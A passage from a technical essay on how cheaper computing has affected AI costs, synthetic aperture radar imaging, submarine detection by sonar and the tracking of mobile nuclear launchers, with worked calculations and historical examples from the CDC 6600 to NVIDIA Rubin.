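| 64-bit arithmetic on an H100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 |
| Both of these changes | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 |
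| 64-bit arithmetic on a B300 | 2 × 10⁸ | 2.2 |
| Memory bandwidth on a B200 | 6 × 10⁷ | 2.3 |

The price of the 6600 makes little difference to the doubling time, but the kind of work matters a great deal. An H100 does 67 teraFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The B300 does only about 1.2 teraFLOP/s, because NVIDIA used the chip space for low-precision circuits. The last row compares bytes fetched from memory. The 6600 could fetch one 60-bit word per cycle, or 75 megabytes a second, and a B200 fetches 7.7 terabytes a second. Memory speed per dollar has improved tens of millions of times, which is thousands of times smaller than the gain in 16-bit arithmetic.

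Using sustained speeds would change little, because both machines fall short of these figures by similar proportions. The 6600's best Linpack result was 16% of three million operations a second, and the GPUs in Reflection AI's training run did useful arithmetic at 21% of their peak rate. Leaving out the inflation adjustment matters more, raising the doubling time in the first row from 1.6 to 1.8 years. Using 64-bit arithmetic as well raises it to 2.0 years.

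ResNet-50, a widely used neural network from 2015 that recognises objects in photographs, needs about 8 billion operations per image. At three million operations a second, the 6600 would have taken 44 minutes to process one image, while a GPU at 10¹⁵ operations a second takes 8 microseconds. If each machine ran around the clock for five years and its purchase price were the only cost, the 6600 would have cost about $420 per image in 2025 dollars, while the GPU would process nearly 500 million images for a dollar.

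In practice the 6600 could hardly have run the network, because ResNet-50 has about 25 million stored numbers, nearly 200 times the number of words in the machine's memory. The network would also have needed training first, and nobody in 1964 had 1.2 million labelled digital photographs to train it on. If training means going through that many photographs 90 times, with three times as much arithmetic per image as running the network, the 6600 would have needed about 27,000 years and the GPU about 43 minutes.

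The GPU, by contrast, could process pictures faster than most disks or camera networks could deliver them. ResNet-50 takes small colour pictures of about 150 kilobytes each, so at one every 8 microseconds the chip would need 19 gigabytes of pictures a second. At this processing speed, the cameras, cables and storage are likely to limit how fast simple recognition can run.

### The price of a given AI ability

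The cost of a given AI ability has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to reach a given score on three tests of language models: difficult science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

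log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × (score) + b₂ × (time)

after converting the scores to a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient b₂ measures how fast the price of the same score changes. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. A task that cost $1,000 would cost $100 to $200 after one year and $10 to $40 after two. Better chips alone, with hardware's two-year doubling time, would have cut the cost to about $710 after one year and $500 after two.

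To separate the causes, the team looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, so a fall in price mostly reflects better technology. After dividing out hardware improvements, the team attributed a factor of about three a year to better methods, including better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The remainder came from shrinking profit margins. The cost of training an image classifier fell two-hundredfold between 2017 and 2021, or nearly fourfold a year, so rapid gains from better methods are not limited to language models.

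Rates varied widely around the average. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Including models that were poor value almost halved the annual factor. The software test had only 21 data points, so its trend is very uncertain. The dataset covers 19 months of language models, which is weak evidence for forecasts that apply a tenfold annual fall to cameras for years ahead.

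The price of using the *best* model rose over the same period, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and produced more text before answering. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. An agency can therefore expect to pay far less for last year's ability, but may pay more if it always wants the most capable analysis.

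### Signs of a slowdown

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPU progress will continue at the rates they measured, because several of its sources are running out. One source was the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, which halved their length twice. A number needs at least one bit, so at most two more halvings remain, and accuracy would suffer well before the second. Chips have also reached the largest area that the printing equipment can handle in one piece. NVIDIA responded, beginning with the B200's generation, by joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU. This makes the product faster but uses more silicon, so speed per dollar improves less.

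Recent products fit this pattern, at least at 16 bits. The B300 costs $10,000 more than the B200 and is no faster. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 1.8 times the B200's after two years, a doubling time of 2.4 years, compared with 1.32 years for earlier top chips. Power consumption has risen from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 for the B300.

A rough estimate of Rubin's price supports the same conclusion. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). By the start of December, shipments had passed 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). If NVIDIA shipped 3,000 racks in that first quarter, each brought in about $6.7 million, or $93,000 per GPU. It probably shipped fewer because production was still growing, which would make the price higher. At $93,000, a dollar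 buys 43 billion FLOP/s at 16 bits, slightly less than it did with the B200. But the Rubin price includes each GPU's share of the rack's other processors and networking, so Rubin probably compares somewhat better than this figure suggests.

But NVIDIA has put most of its effort elsewhere. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.5 times the B200's, well ahead of the long-term trend, and its 8-bit speed is nearly four times the B300's. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that a Rubin rack produces text at a tenth of the cost per token of the equivalent B200 system. None of the gains in speed or bandwidth is tenfold, and each chip costs more, so the rest of the saving would have to come from software, faster links between chips and a favourable choice of task. NVIDIA based the figure on a single model with long inputs and notes that performance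 may change, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

The evidence for whole supercomputers is mixed. The Next Platform's *Show Me The Money* compared the Cray-1 with Aurora, which Intel then planned for 2018. Aurora would be 1.1 billion times as fast but cost five times as much after inflation, so value for money would rise only 225 million times. That still meant value for money doubled every 1.5 years for 64-bit arithmetic. Aurora arrived in 2023 on a $500 million contract and was about eleven times as fast as planned, which kept it close to the same trend.

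The next test of whether 64-bit computing is still getting cheaper is Discovery, a machine due in 2028 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The answer depends on its price, which nobody has published. The Next Platform estimates that Discovery will be 42.5 billion times as fast as the Cray-1 and guesses that it will cost $4 billion. At that price, it would offer less than half of Aurora's speed per dollar. The same article mentions a report of $500 million, which would give it more than three times Aurora's speed per dollar. The article also says that demand from AI companies has made GPUs much more expensive than they would otherwise have been, and laboratories have to pay those prices too.

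### Memory, electricity and rent

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so a rack of 72 GPUs has 576, and building a thousand racks a month takes 576,000 stacks. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that demand from data centres has created a shortage of memory chips that raises prices and could slow AI development.

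The direct effect on the price of an AI system seems modest so far. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reports an estimate that HBM accounts for $1.5 million of the cost of a next-generation NVIDIA rack, or about 7% of the total. If the price of that memory doubled and NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, the rack would cost about 7% more. The full effect would be larger, because a rack also contains a lot of ordinary memory. Shilov reports that rising costs have already led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

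Memory has also held back the hardware. In autumn 2026 NVIDIA reduced Rubin's official memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second and left its computing speed unchanged, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The cause could be difficulty in making the new memory rather than the shortage. A program now has to do 208 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the 16-bit circuits busy, up from 182. Programs that do fewer will run about 13% slower than the earlier bandwidth figure led buyers to expect.

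Electricity restricts how many GPUs a company can run more than it adds to their cost. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one per 2.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each GPU costs about $1,750 a year, very little next to the price of the chip. But a company needs another 100 megawatts from the grid to add another 40,000 GPUs, however cheap the chips are. Hsiao notes that NVIDIA now advertises Rubin partly on its output per megawatt.

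Shortages are likely to affect renters first. A $40,000 GPU that runs continuously for five years costs its owner about 91 cents an hour, before electricity and staff. A 7% rise in the purchase price would add about 6 cents. When chips are scarce, though, owners can raise rents by much more, even on chips they bought years earlier at the old price. An agency with its own GPUs is not affected until it has to replace them.

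## Radar images computed from raw echoes

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) records only radio echoes, which look like noise. Turning them into an image takes a long calculation, whereas a camera can produce a picture without a computer. SAR is therefore the kind of surveillance that growth in computing power is most likely to have changed directly.

In the late 1940s, the US Army was looking for a way to watch the ground at night and through cloud. Radar could do both, but useful detail seemed to require an antenna about the size of a football field, according to a short history in IEEE-USA InSight. In 1951 Carl Wiley, an engineer at Goodyear, suggested that analysing the echoes could replace most of the antenna.

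### Imitating a long antenna

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. An echo that arrives a microsecond later comes from 150 metres further away. The radar can separate objects along its line of sight if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. The radar on Seasat, an ocean-watching satellite that NASA launched in 1978, had a bandwidth of 19 megahertz, so it could separate objects about 8 metres apart.

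Detail along the flight path is harder to get, because the beam spreads as it travels and echoes from everything at the same distance within it arrive together. The width of the beam is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the length of the antenna. McDonough, Raff and Kerr give the figures for Seasat in *Image Formation from Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar Signals*. With a wavelength of 23.5 centimetres, an altitude of 800 kilometres and an 11-metre antenna, the beam was 17 kilometres wide on the ground. Even one-kilometre detail would have required an antenna 188 metres long. According to NASA, 10-metre detail from orbit at a wavelength of 5 centimetres would require an antenna 4,250 metres long.

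A long antenna gets its sharpness by adding up the signals that arrive along its length. Waves from straight ahead reach every part of it in step and reinforce one another, while waves from other directions arrive out of step and mostly cancel. In *Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Louis Cutrona explains how a small antenna can collect the same signals one at a time. The radar moves along a line, sends a pulse from each position and stores the echo. Once it has travelled far enough, the stored echoes closely resemble those that a real antenna of that length would have received. The radar must record each echo's phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle) as well as its strength.

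A computer can then work out each pixel in four steps:

1. Calculate the distance R between that point on the ground and the antenna at the time of each pulse.
2. Find the echo in that pulse's record that arrived after a round trip of 2R.
3. Turn its phase back by 4πR/λ, the angle through which a wave of length λ turns on that trip.
4. Add up the results for all the pulses.

Echoes from an object at that point now have the same phase, so they add up to a large number. Echoes from elsewhere have mixed phases and largely cancel.

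Step 3 is a large correction. Seasat had each point in view for about 2.5 seconds, in which it moved 17 kilometres relative to the ground. At either end of that stretch it was about 45 metres further from the point than in the middle, which made the round trip some 380 wavelengths longer. Without the correction, which Cutrona calls focusing, the echoes soon drift out of step and only a short stretch of the flight is usable. His formula for an unfocused radar, ½√(λR), gives about 220 metres for Seasat. With focusing, the result is much better:

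synthetic length = λR / L

resolution = λR / (2 × synthetic length) = L / 2

L is the length of the real antenna, and the 2 appears because moving the radar changes both the outward and the return trip. Distance and wavelength cancel out, so Seasat's 11-metre antenna could resolve 5.5 metres from 800 kilometres away. A smaller antenna gives finer detail because its wider beam keeps each point in view for longer. But it also collects a weaker signal, so designers cannot shrink it indefinitely.

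Radar imaging works at night because the radar supplies its own illumination. Most of the signal also passes through clouds, because cloud droplets are thousands of times smaller than the wavelengths these radars use.

### Film and lenses

Computers in the 1950s were far too slow for this sum, so a group at the University of Michigan that included Cutrona and Emmett Leith, later a pioneer of holography, did it with light instead. The radar's receiver controlled the brightness of a line on a cathode-ray tube, and a strip of film moving past the tube recorded one line per pulse. Each object on the ground left a row of light and dark stripes on the film, widely spaced in the middle and closer together towards the ends.

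*On the application of coherent optical processing techniques to synthetic-aperture radar* (Cutrona, Leith and colleagues, 1966) compares this striped pattern to a Fresnel lens, a flat lens made of fine bands. A laser beam passing through the stripes converges on a bright spot, the image of the object. The light passes through every pattern on the film at once, so the whole sum takes no longer than the exposure. The spacing of the stripes depends on the object's distance, so different parts of the film focus at different depths. The Michigan group corrected for this with specially shaped lenses.

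The system was producing good images from aircraft by 1957. In December 1964, two months after Control Data delivered the first 6600, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, launched the first imaging radar into orbit on a satellite called Quill. Butterworth (2002) writes in *Quill*, a declassified history of the satellite, that computers of the day needed weeks to produce a few crude images. Quill returned some of its film in a capsule and also radioed its echoes to ground stations, which recorded them on film. Its 15-foot antenna achieved a resolution of 7.5 feet along the flight path, half the antenna's length. The satellite covered more than 100,000 square miles of the United States and produced useful images of nearly 80% of that area, according to a later NRO history by Charlston (2011). Bad weather affected the images only in a small area of intense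 rain.

The NRO never launched the second Quill satellite, although optics had solved the computing problem. The Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out a nuclear attack, wanted radar images to check what its bombs had destroyed. But some CIA officials resisted, and Charlston writes that intelligence agencies, used to photographs, saw little use for radar until it offered much finer detail. He adds that Quill's resolution was almost three times better than that of the early spy-satellite cameras, but that can hardly apply to detail across the flight path, where Quill resolved only about 75 feet on the ground. A better computer would not have improved that figure or extended the life of the batteries, which allowed at most 80 minutes of radar in total.

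### The same sum on a CDC 6600

Suppose an analyst wants an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels from 10,000 pulses. Each of the 100 million pixels needs a contribution from every pulse. At 10 operations per contribution, the total is

10⁸ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹³ operations

The 6600 would have taken 39 days at three million operations a second, or eight months at the higher of its Linpack speeds. A GPU that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s needs one second. That rate is modest, since Rubin's 32-bit peak is 13 times higher.

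GPUs run much faster on shorter numbers, but that speed is of little use here because the calculation has to track a distance of hundreds of kilometres to within a fraction of a wavelength. Near 800,000 metres, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 6 centimetres apart, which is too coarse for many radars. In 16-bit BF16, they are about 4 kilometres apart. Programmers can instead use 64-bit numbers for the distances or measure them from a nearby reference point.

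Processing the data by pattern matching, rather than computing every pixel separately, reduces the work several hundredfold. Every object at a given distance leaves nearly the same pattern in the data, shifted along the flight path, so the computer can slide one reference pattern along the data and record where it matches. A Fourier transform, which converts a list of samples into the strengths of the frequencies it contains, reduces this sliding to one multiplication per frequency. The *fast* Fourier transform splits the list into two halves, transforms each half the same way and combines the results, which takes about 5N log₂N operations for N samples.

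A fast Fourier transform of 10,000 samples takes about 660,000 operations. Each of the 10,000 distances needs one transform, 10,000 multiplications of six operations each, and a second transform to convert the result back. That is 1.4 million operations per distance, or 14 billion for the image. The radar also sends long pulses, which carry more energy than short ones, and compressing these to recover fine detail in distance takes about 14 billion more. The CDC 6600 could have done all 28 billion operations in 2.6 hours, or 16 hours at its Linpack speed. Few programmers in 1964 would have known the method, though, because James Cooley and John Tukey published the modern version in 1965.

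The data would not have fitted into the 6600's central memory. Even with the strength and phase of each sample packed into one 60-bit word, the 100 million samples would have filled it 763 times. It could have held only 13 of the 10,000 pulses at once.

The CDC 6600 could have compressed the pulses one by one and written them to tape, but for each distance the next step needs one sample from every pulse. Those samples would have been spread across more than 40 reels, which a single drive would have taken 2.3 hours to read once. A program that picked out the samples for ten distances on each pass would have needed a thousand passes, or 96 days. Sorting the samples in stages across several drives would have cut this to a few passes, but each would still have taken almost as long as the arithmetic.

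### Seasat and the hours per image

Engineers at the Canadian company MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates (MDA) made the first digital image from Seasat's data in November 1978. It showed the St. Lawrence River near Trois-Rivières in Quebec, according to GoGeomatics' *MDA receives IEEE Engineering Milestone Award*. A short circuit had permanently disabled the satellite in October. Orth (2018) recalls in *The Geometry of Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar* that no civilian model existed for an orbiting radar above a rotating planet, so the team had to derive one before it could calculate the phase corrections.

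Early digital processors typically took 20 hours to process a Seasat scene, according to a report in the proceedings of a 1984 mapping conference, *XVth ISPRS Congress (Part A2)*. Array processors, add-on machines for repetitive arithmetic, reduced this to a few hours. McDonough and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory needed about five hours for a scene 100 kilometres square. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed 2.7 hours, about 580 times as long as the satellite had taken to record the data.

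APL's array processor had a peak speed of 11 megaFLOP/s, only 2.4 times that of the 6600, though APL's equipment presumably cost far less than a 6600. It also had disks and 13 times as many words of memory. After compressing each pulse, the program sorted the samples into 84 disk files, each covering 64 neighbouring distances, and later read back one file at a time. Much of the progress between 1964 and the early 1980s therefore came from the fast Fourier transform, more memory and disks.

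The arithmetic was also more complicated than in the simple example. An object's distance from the satellite changed while it was in view, so its echoes drifted across several columns of the data, and the program had to shift them back. The satellite's recorded position was often too inaccurate for focusing, so APL's program made two images from different parts of the flight, measured the misalignment between them and adjusted its phase corrections to match.

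Radar images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern that appears when echoes from small surfaces within one pixel reinforce or cancel one another. Averaging four images from different parts of the beam reduced the speckle but lost most of the detail, so standard Seasat images resolved about 25 metres instead of 5.5.

Seasat's radar collected about 42 hours of data, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility, or roughly 10,000 scenes of 15 seconds each. One processor running around the clock at APL's speed would have needed almost six years to process them, and one of the 20-hour processors about 23 years. Optical equipment could keep up with the satellite, so laboratories still used it in the mid-1980s for a first look at their data. But film recorded a narrower range of brightness, and the equipment could not correct focus automatically.

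Special-purpose hardware could soon process echoes from smaller radars as fast as they arrived. Sandia National Laboratories' *Program Achievements Timeline* lists a radar that mapped a strip of ground in real time at one-metre resolution in 1986, and 100-pound radars with real-time processing in operational use by 1997. Yet as late as 2013, only about 20% of Seasat's data had been processed digitally, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Alaska Satellite Facility debuts new image collection* (2013). An ordinary computer could have handled the arithmetic long before then, but presumably nobody had wanted the remaining images enough to pay for recovering them from old tapes.

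### Commercial radar satellites

The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites in series and sells both the satellites and their images. In November 2026 it announced its fifth generation, with a design resolution as fine as 11 centimetres (Jewett (2026), in *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). That is about 50 times finer than the limit set by Seasat's antenna.

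To resolve details of 11 centimetres, the satellite has to keep its beam on one spot, because a sweeping beam can resolve only about half the antenna's length, and half the length of any practical antenna is far more than that. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a distance of 700 kilometres, this resolution requires a synthetic antenna about 95 kilometres long, which the satellite covers in 13 seconds. Equally fine detail in distance requires a bandwidth of about 1.4 gigahertz, over 70 times Seasat's. These improvements come from antennas that can steer their beams and from faster radio electronics.

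The arithmetic is now the easy part of making a radar image. An image of a 5-kilometre square at 11 centimetres per pixel has about two billion pixels. A GPU running at 10¹³ FLOP/s could form it by direct summation in about a minute and a half. Fast Fourier transforms would take less than a tenth of a second, plus the time for corrections.

Electrical power is a tighter limit, because a radar has to illuminate everything it images. Seasat's radar drew about 216 watts on average, with peaks of 1,000, and could run for only ten minutes in each 100-minute orbit. It was on for less than 2% of the whole mission. Better solar panels, batteries and amplifiers allow more images per orbit. A lower orbit does too, because signal strength in the finished image falls with the cube of the distance, so moving from 800 to 550 kilometres roughly triples it.

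Smaller satellites and cheaper launches made it affordable to fly many radars at once. Canada's Radarsat-1, launched in 1995, weighed 2,750 kilograms and was almost the only payload on its rocket. ICEYE's first satellite, launched in 2018, weighed less than 100 kilograms. In 2019 SpaceX began to offer space on shared rockets at $1 million for up to 200 kilograms, a price a start-up could pay. ICEYE launched three more satellites around the start of December 2026, one of them for MDA's new CHORUS system (SatNews, *ICEYE Launches Three SAR Satellites Including MDA CHORUS X-Band Spacecraft*, 2026).

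The revisit time, the wait between chances to image the same place, depends largely on the number of satellites, and faster chips do not shorten it. Suppose a satellite in a near-polar orbit circles the Earth 15 times a day and can aim its radar anywhere within strips totalling 600 kilometres in width. It crosses the equator 30 times a day and can reach 18,000 of its 40,000 kilometres, so a given place there comes within reach about once every 2.2 days. With 24 well-spaced satellites, the average wait falls to 2.2 hours, and with 104 it is about half an hour.

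ICEYE aims to build two satellites a week to meet demand from European militaries (Ruitenberg, 2026, *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges*). But each satellite has the power and time to image only a few of the thousands of possible targets it passes over.

### Finding objects and changes

Processing the data on the satellite can shorten the delay between recording an echo and acting on it. At two bytes per sample, the raw data for the 5-kilometre square would be about 4 gigabytes, which takes over a minute to send at 500 million bits a second. The satellite may also have to wait until it passes a ground station. If it forms the image itself and picks out the ships, it can send a short list of their positions through a relay satellite. A data-centre GPU is poorly suited to this because a B300 draws five times as much power as Seasat's whole radar. A small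 chip that sustains a hundredth of the GPU's 10¹³ FLOP/s would still form the image in about seven seconds using fast Fourier transforms.

Ships are the easiest targets because steel reflects radar much more strongly than open water does. APL's Seasat images showed a ship in the English Channel and its wake. A simple detector compares each pixel with the average of its surroundings and flags those that exceed it by a set margin. If speckle causes one false alarm per million pixels, an image of 100 million pixels produces 100 false alarms. Requiring several adjacent bright pixels removes most of these but also makes the detector miss some small boats.

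On land, buildings, fences and rocks also reflect strongly, so software has to recognise an object's shape, which changes with the angle of the radar. Sandia lists a 1991 system for aided target recognition that worked in near real time and ran at a trillion operations a second. An H100's peak speed is hundreds of times higher with 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for a neural network that examines finished images. Computing speed is therefore unlikely to limit recognition today. A more plausible obstacle is a shortage of labelled radar images of the right objects, including the mobile missile launchers that militaries most want to find.

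Comparing two images of the same place avoids some of this difficulty, because anything that has not moved cancels out. The simplest method subtracts one image's brightness from the other's, which reveals a vehicle that has arrived or left. A more sensitive method compares phases. If the ground sinks by a millimetre, the wave's round trip grows by two millimetres, which shifts the phase of a 3-centimetre wave by 24 degrees. Scientists use this method to watch volcanoes swell, and it can also reveal tyre tracks too faint to change the image's brightness. The satellite has to return to almost exactly the same position for the phases to match, and the method works poorly over forest, where wind moves the leaves between passes.

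## The search for missile submarines and mobile launchers

Radar satellites cannot detect a submarine on patrol, because seawater absorbs their radio waves within centimetres. Navies listen for submarines instead, and how far away they can hear one depends mainly on how noisy it and the surrounding sea are. Cheaper computing helps more in finding missiles on trucks, because they travel in the open air, where radar and cameras work.

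### Assured retaliation

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by ensuring that it could strike back afterwards, which strategists call assured retaliation or a second-strike capability. If enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, launching one would be suicidal even for a much stronger country.

A state can protect its nuclear weapons from attack by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that the United States has silos, bombers and submarines, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

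An attacker would have to find almost all the hidden weapons at once. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a country has five submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even with a 99% chance against each, there is a 5% risk that at least one survives to fire.

### Passive sonar and SOSUS

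Passive sonar picks up sound with underwater microphones, called hydrophones, and analyses it. A nuclear submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller make noise, and low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres through deep water. Listening does not give away the listener, but it reveals only the direction of the sound. To work out the distance, a navy needs a second array somewhere else, or a moving listener that takes several bearings.

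The US Navy began building the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of hydrophones fixed to the seabed, in the 1950s. By 1962 it had listening stations across the oceans, according to the Office of Naval Research fact sheet *The Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS)*. Cables carried the sound ashore, where machines split it into frequencies and printed the result on paper. Rotating machinery showed up as steady lines that trained operators could recognise. Analogue equipment did this analysis before digital computers could, as it had with the first radar images.

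Geography also made Soviet submarines easier to track, because they had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. They were louder than American submarines, and US attack submarines followed some of them throughout their patrols. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy doubts that the Navy could ever have destroyed the whole Soviet submarine force in a single attack, though he accepts that it tracked submarines well between the 1960s and the 1980s.

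### The sonar equation

Engineers measure sound in decibels. Adding 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten, so a loss of 30 decibels leaves a thousandth of the original. The sonar equation adds up everything that helps or hinders the listener:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain) − detection threshold

The source level is the submarine's own noise, and the transmission loss is how much that noise fades before it reaches the hydrophones. Array gain is the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio from combining many hydrophones, and the detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the background before the operator or software reports it. Detection becomes likely once the signal excess, the margin above that threshold, rises above zero.

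If a submarine has a source level of 140 decibels and the sea has a noise level of 70, a listener with an array gain of 20 and, for simplicity, a threshold of zero can detect it until the transmission loss reaches 140 − 70 + 20 = 90 decibels. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 log₁₀ of the distance in metres, which gives a range of about 32 kilometres. For a submarine 30 decibels quieter, the maximum loss is 60 decibels and the range is one kilometre.

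Actual sonar detection ranges vary widely because layers of warm and cold water bend sound. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming seas will change the path of sound and how well submarines can hide as a result.

To recover the lost 30 decibels, the navy could use more hydrophones. Adding up their signals strengthens sound from one direction, as in an imaging radar, while noise that differs from one hydrophone to the next partly cancels. If the noise at each of N hydrophones is independent, the gain is

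array gain = 10 log₁₀ N

The original 20 decibels needed 100 hydrophones. Another 30 decibels takes a thousand times as many, or 100,000.

Hydrophones in an array need to be about half a wavelength apart, which is 7.5 metres for a sound of 100 cycles a second, because closer neighbours would pick up nearly the same noise. At that spacing, a line of 100 hydrophones stretches for 750 metres, and a line of 100,000 would stretch for 750 kilometres. Sound reaching the two ends of the longer line would have passed through such different water that the signals would no longer match.

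A square grid of hydrophones would be only 2.4 kilometres across, but its detection range would be no greater than the old array's once was. With a range of 32 kilometres, each site would cover about 3,100 square kilometres, so watching ten million square kilometres of ocean would take about 3,200 sites and 320 million hydrophones.

### What more computing adds

A computer can point a hydrophone array in many directions at once, forming a beam in each, by delaying each hydrophone's signal by a different amount before adding the signals together. With 100 hydrophones, 100 beams and 1,000 samples a second, this takes about 20 million operations a second, seven times what the CDC 6600 could perform. With a thousand times as many hydrophones and a thousand times as many beams, it would take 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 15% of the 32-bit peak of one Rubin chip. The hydrophones and the cables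 to connect them would be far harder to provide than the computing power.

Computers can also combine sound over a longer time. Listening a thousand times longer gains 30 decibels for a perfectly steady tone. The same gain for irregular noise requires listening a million times longer, because the gain in decibels grows half as fast. One minute of listening would become 17 hours for the tone and almost two years for the noise. A submarine moving at 5 knots travels about 150 kilometres in 17 hours.

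Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that random changes in the ocean also scramble the signal over time and distance, which limits both remedies. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks new processing methods are unlikely to make up for submarines becoming quieter.

Better classification is the most promising use of AI. A neural network trained on recordings might recognise a submarine in a faint pattern of lines that an operator would dismiss as a fishing boat, which would lower the detection threshold. A gain of 3 decibels would increase the range in the example from 1 kilometre to 1.4. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during its 2026 Pacific exercise.

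Lowering the detection threshold also lets in more false alarms. Stefanick writes that searching a large area can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 false contacts an hour. Tracking software then tries to link contacts into plausible paths, and some of those paths will consist of false contacts. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose real targets "even with unlimited computing resources".

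### Searching, following and hiding

A short detection range makes the search extremely slow. A hunter that moves at 10 kilometres an hour and hears for one kilometre on either side covers 20 square kilometres an hour, so it needs T = 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, to sweep a million square kilometres once. Even then it may have missed its target, because a moving submarine can wander into water that the hunter has already searched. For a random search, the chance of success after time t is

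P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance of finding a submarine is 63% after one full sweep's worth of searching, 95% after three and 99% after 4.6. A single attack submarine would therefore need 17 years for a 95% chance. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, by Stefanick's count, and together they would need about four months. With the old detection range of 32 kilometres, they would need four days.

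A navy doesn't have to search for a submarine if it detects the boat leaving port and follows it. But a follower that can hear only the direction of its target has to manoeuvre to estimate the distance, so it must be faster than the target without being louder. American submarines had both advantages over Soviet ones, and Stefanick doubts that they will regain them over modern Russian and Chinese boats. Underwater drones rarely have the endurance to follow a nuclear submarine for long. Quiet submarines can be hard to detect even at very close range. In 2009, for example, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

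Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in "bastions", waters near home that their aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can defend. There the hunter risks becoming the target. Stefanick compares the two searches with a simple rule:

chance that the defender detects first = a / (a + b)

Here a is the rate at which the defender's sensors detect intruders, and b is the rate at which the intruder finds missile submarines. If a is three times b, the defender detects the intruder first three times out of four, and adding sensors improves those odds. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

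Other countermeasures need little computing. Flexible mountings keep machinery vibrations away from the hull, and coatings absorb the sound pulses that active sonar sends out to detect echoes. The submarine can usually hear those pulses from much further away than the sender can detect the echo, so it has time to leave. Decoys can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Better sonar software may be able to reject crude recordings, but the submarine's side can use AI to make more convincing ones.

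### Lieber and Press on mobile launchers

*The New Era of Counterforce*, by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), makes the best-known argument that hiding places are disappearing. It argues that computing has weakened both hardening and concealment as defenses against counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. More accurate missiles threaten silos, and better remote sensing threatens anything that relies on staying hidden.

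The effect of accuracy on silos is easy to calculate with a standard formula:

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((R/M)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and M is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If the two are equal, a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. Halving M raises that chance to 94% with the same warhead. In a related article, Lieber and Press add that accurate attacks could be designed to cause very little fallout, which would remove one reason for restraint.

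"The New Era of Counterforce" uses the mobile launcher as its main example of concealment. It models how much of North Korea's road network could be watched by radar satellites and drones. North Korea is relatively easy to search because it is small and drones can see well into it from outside its borders. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times.

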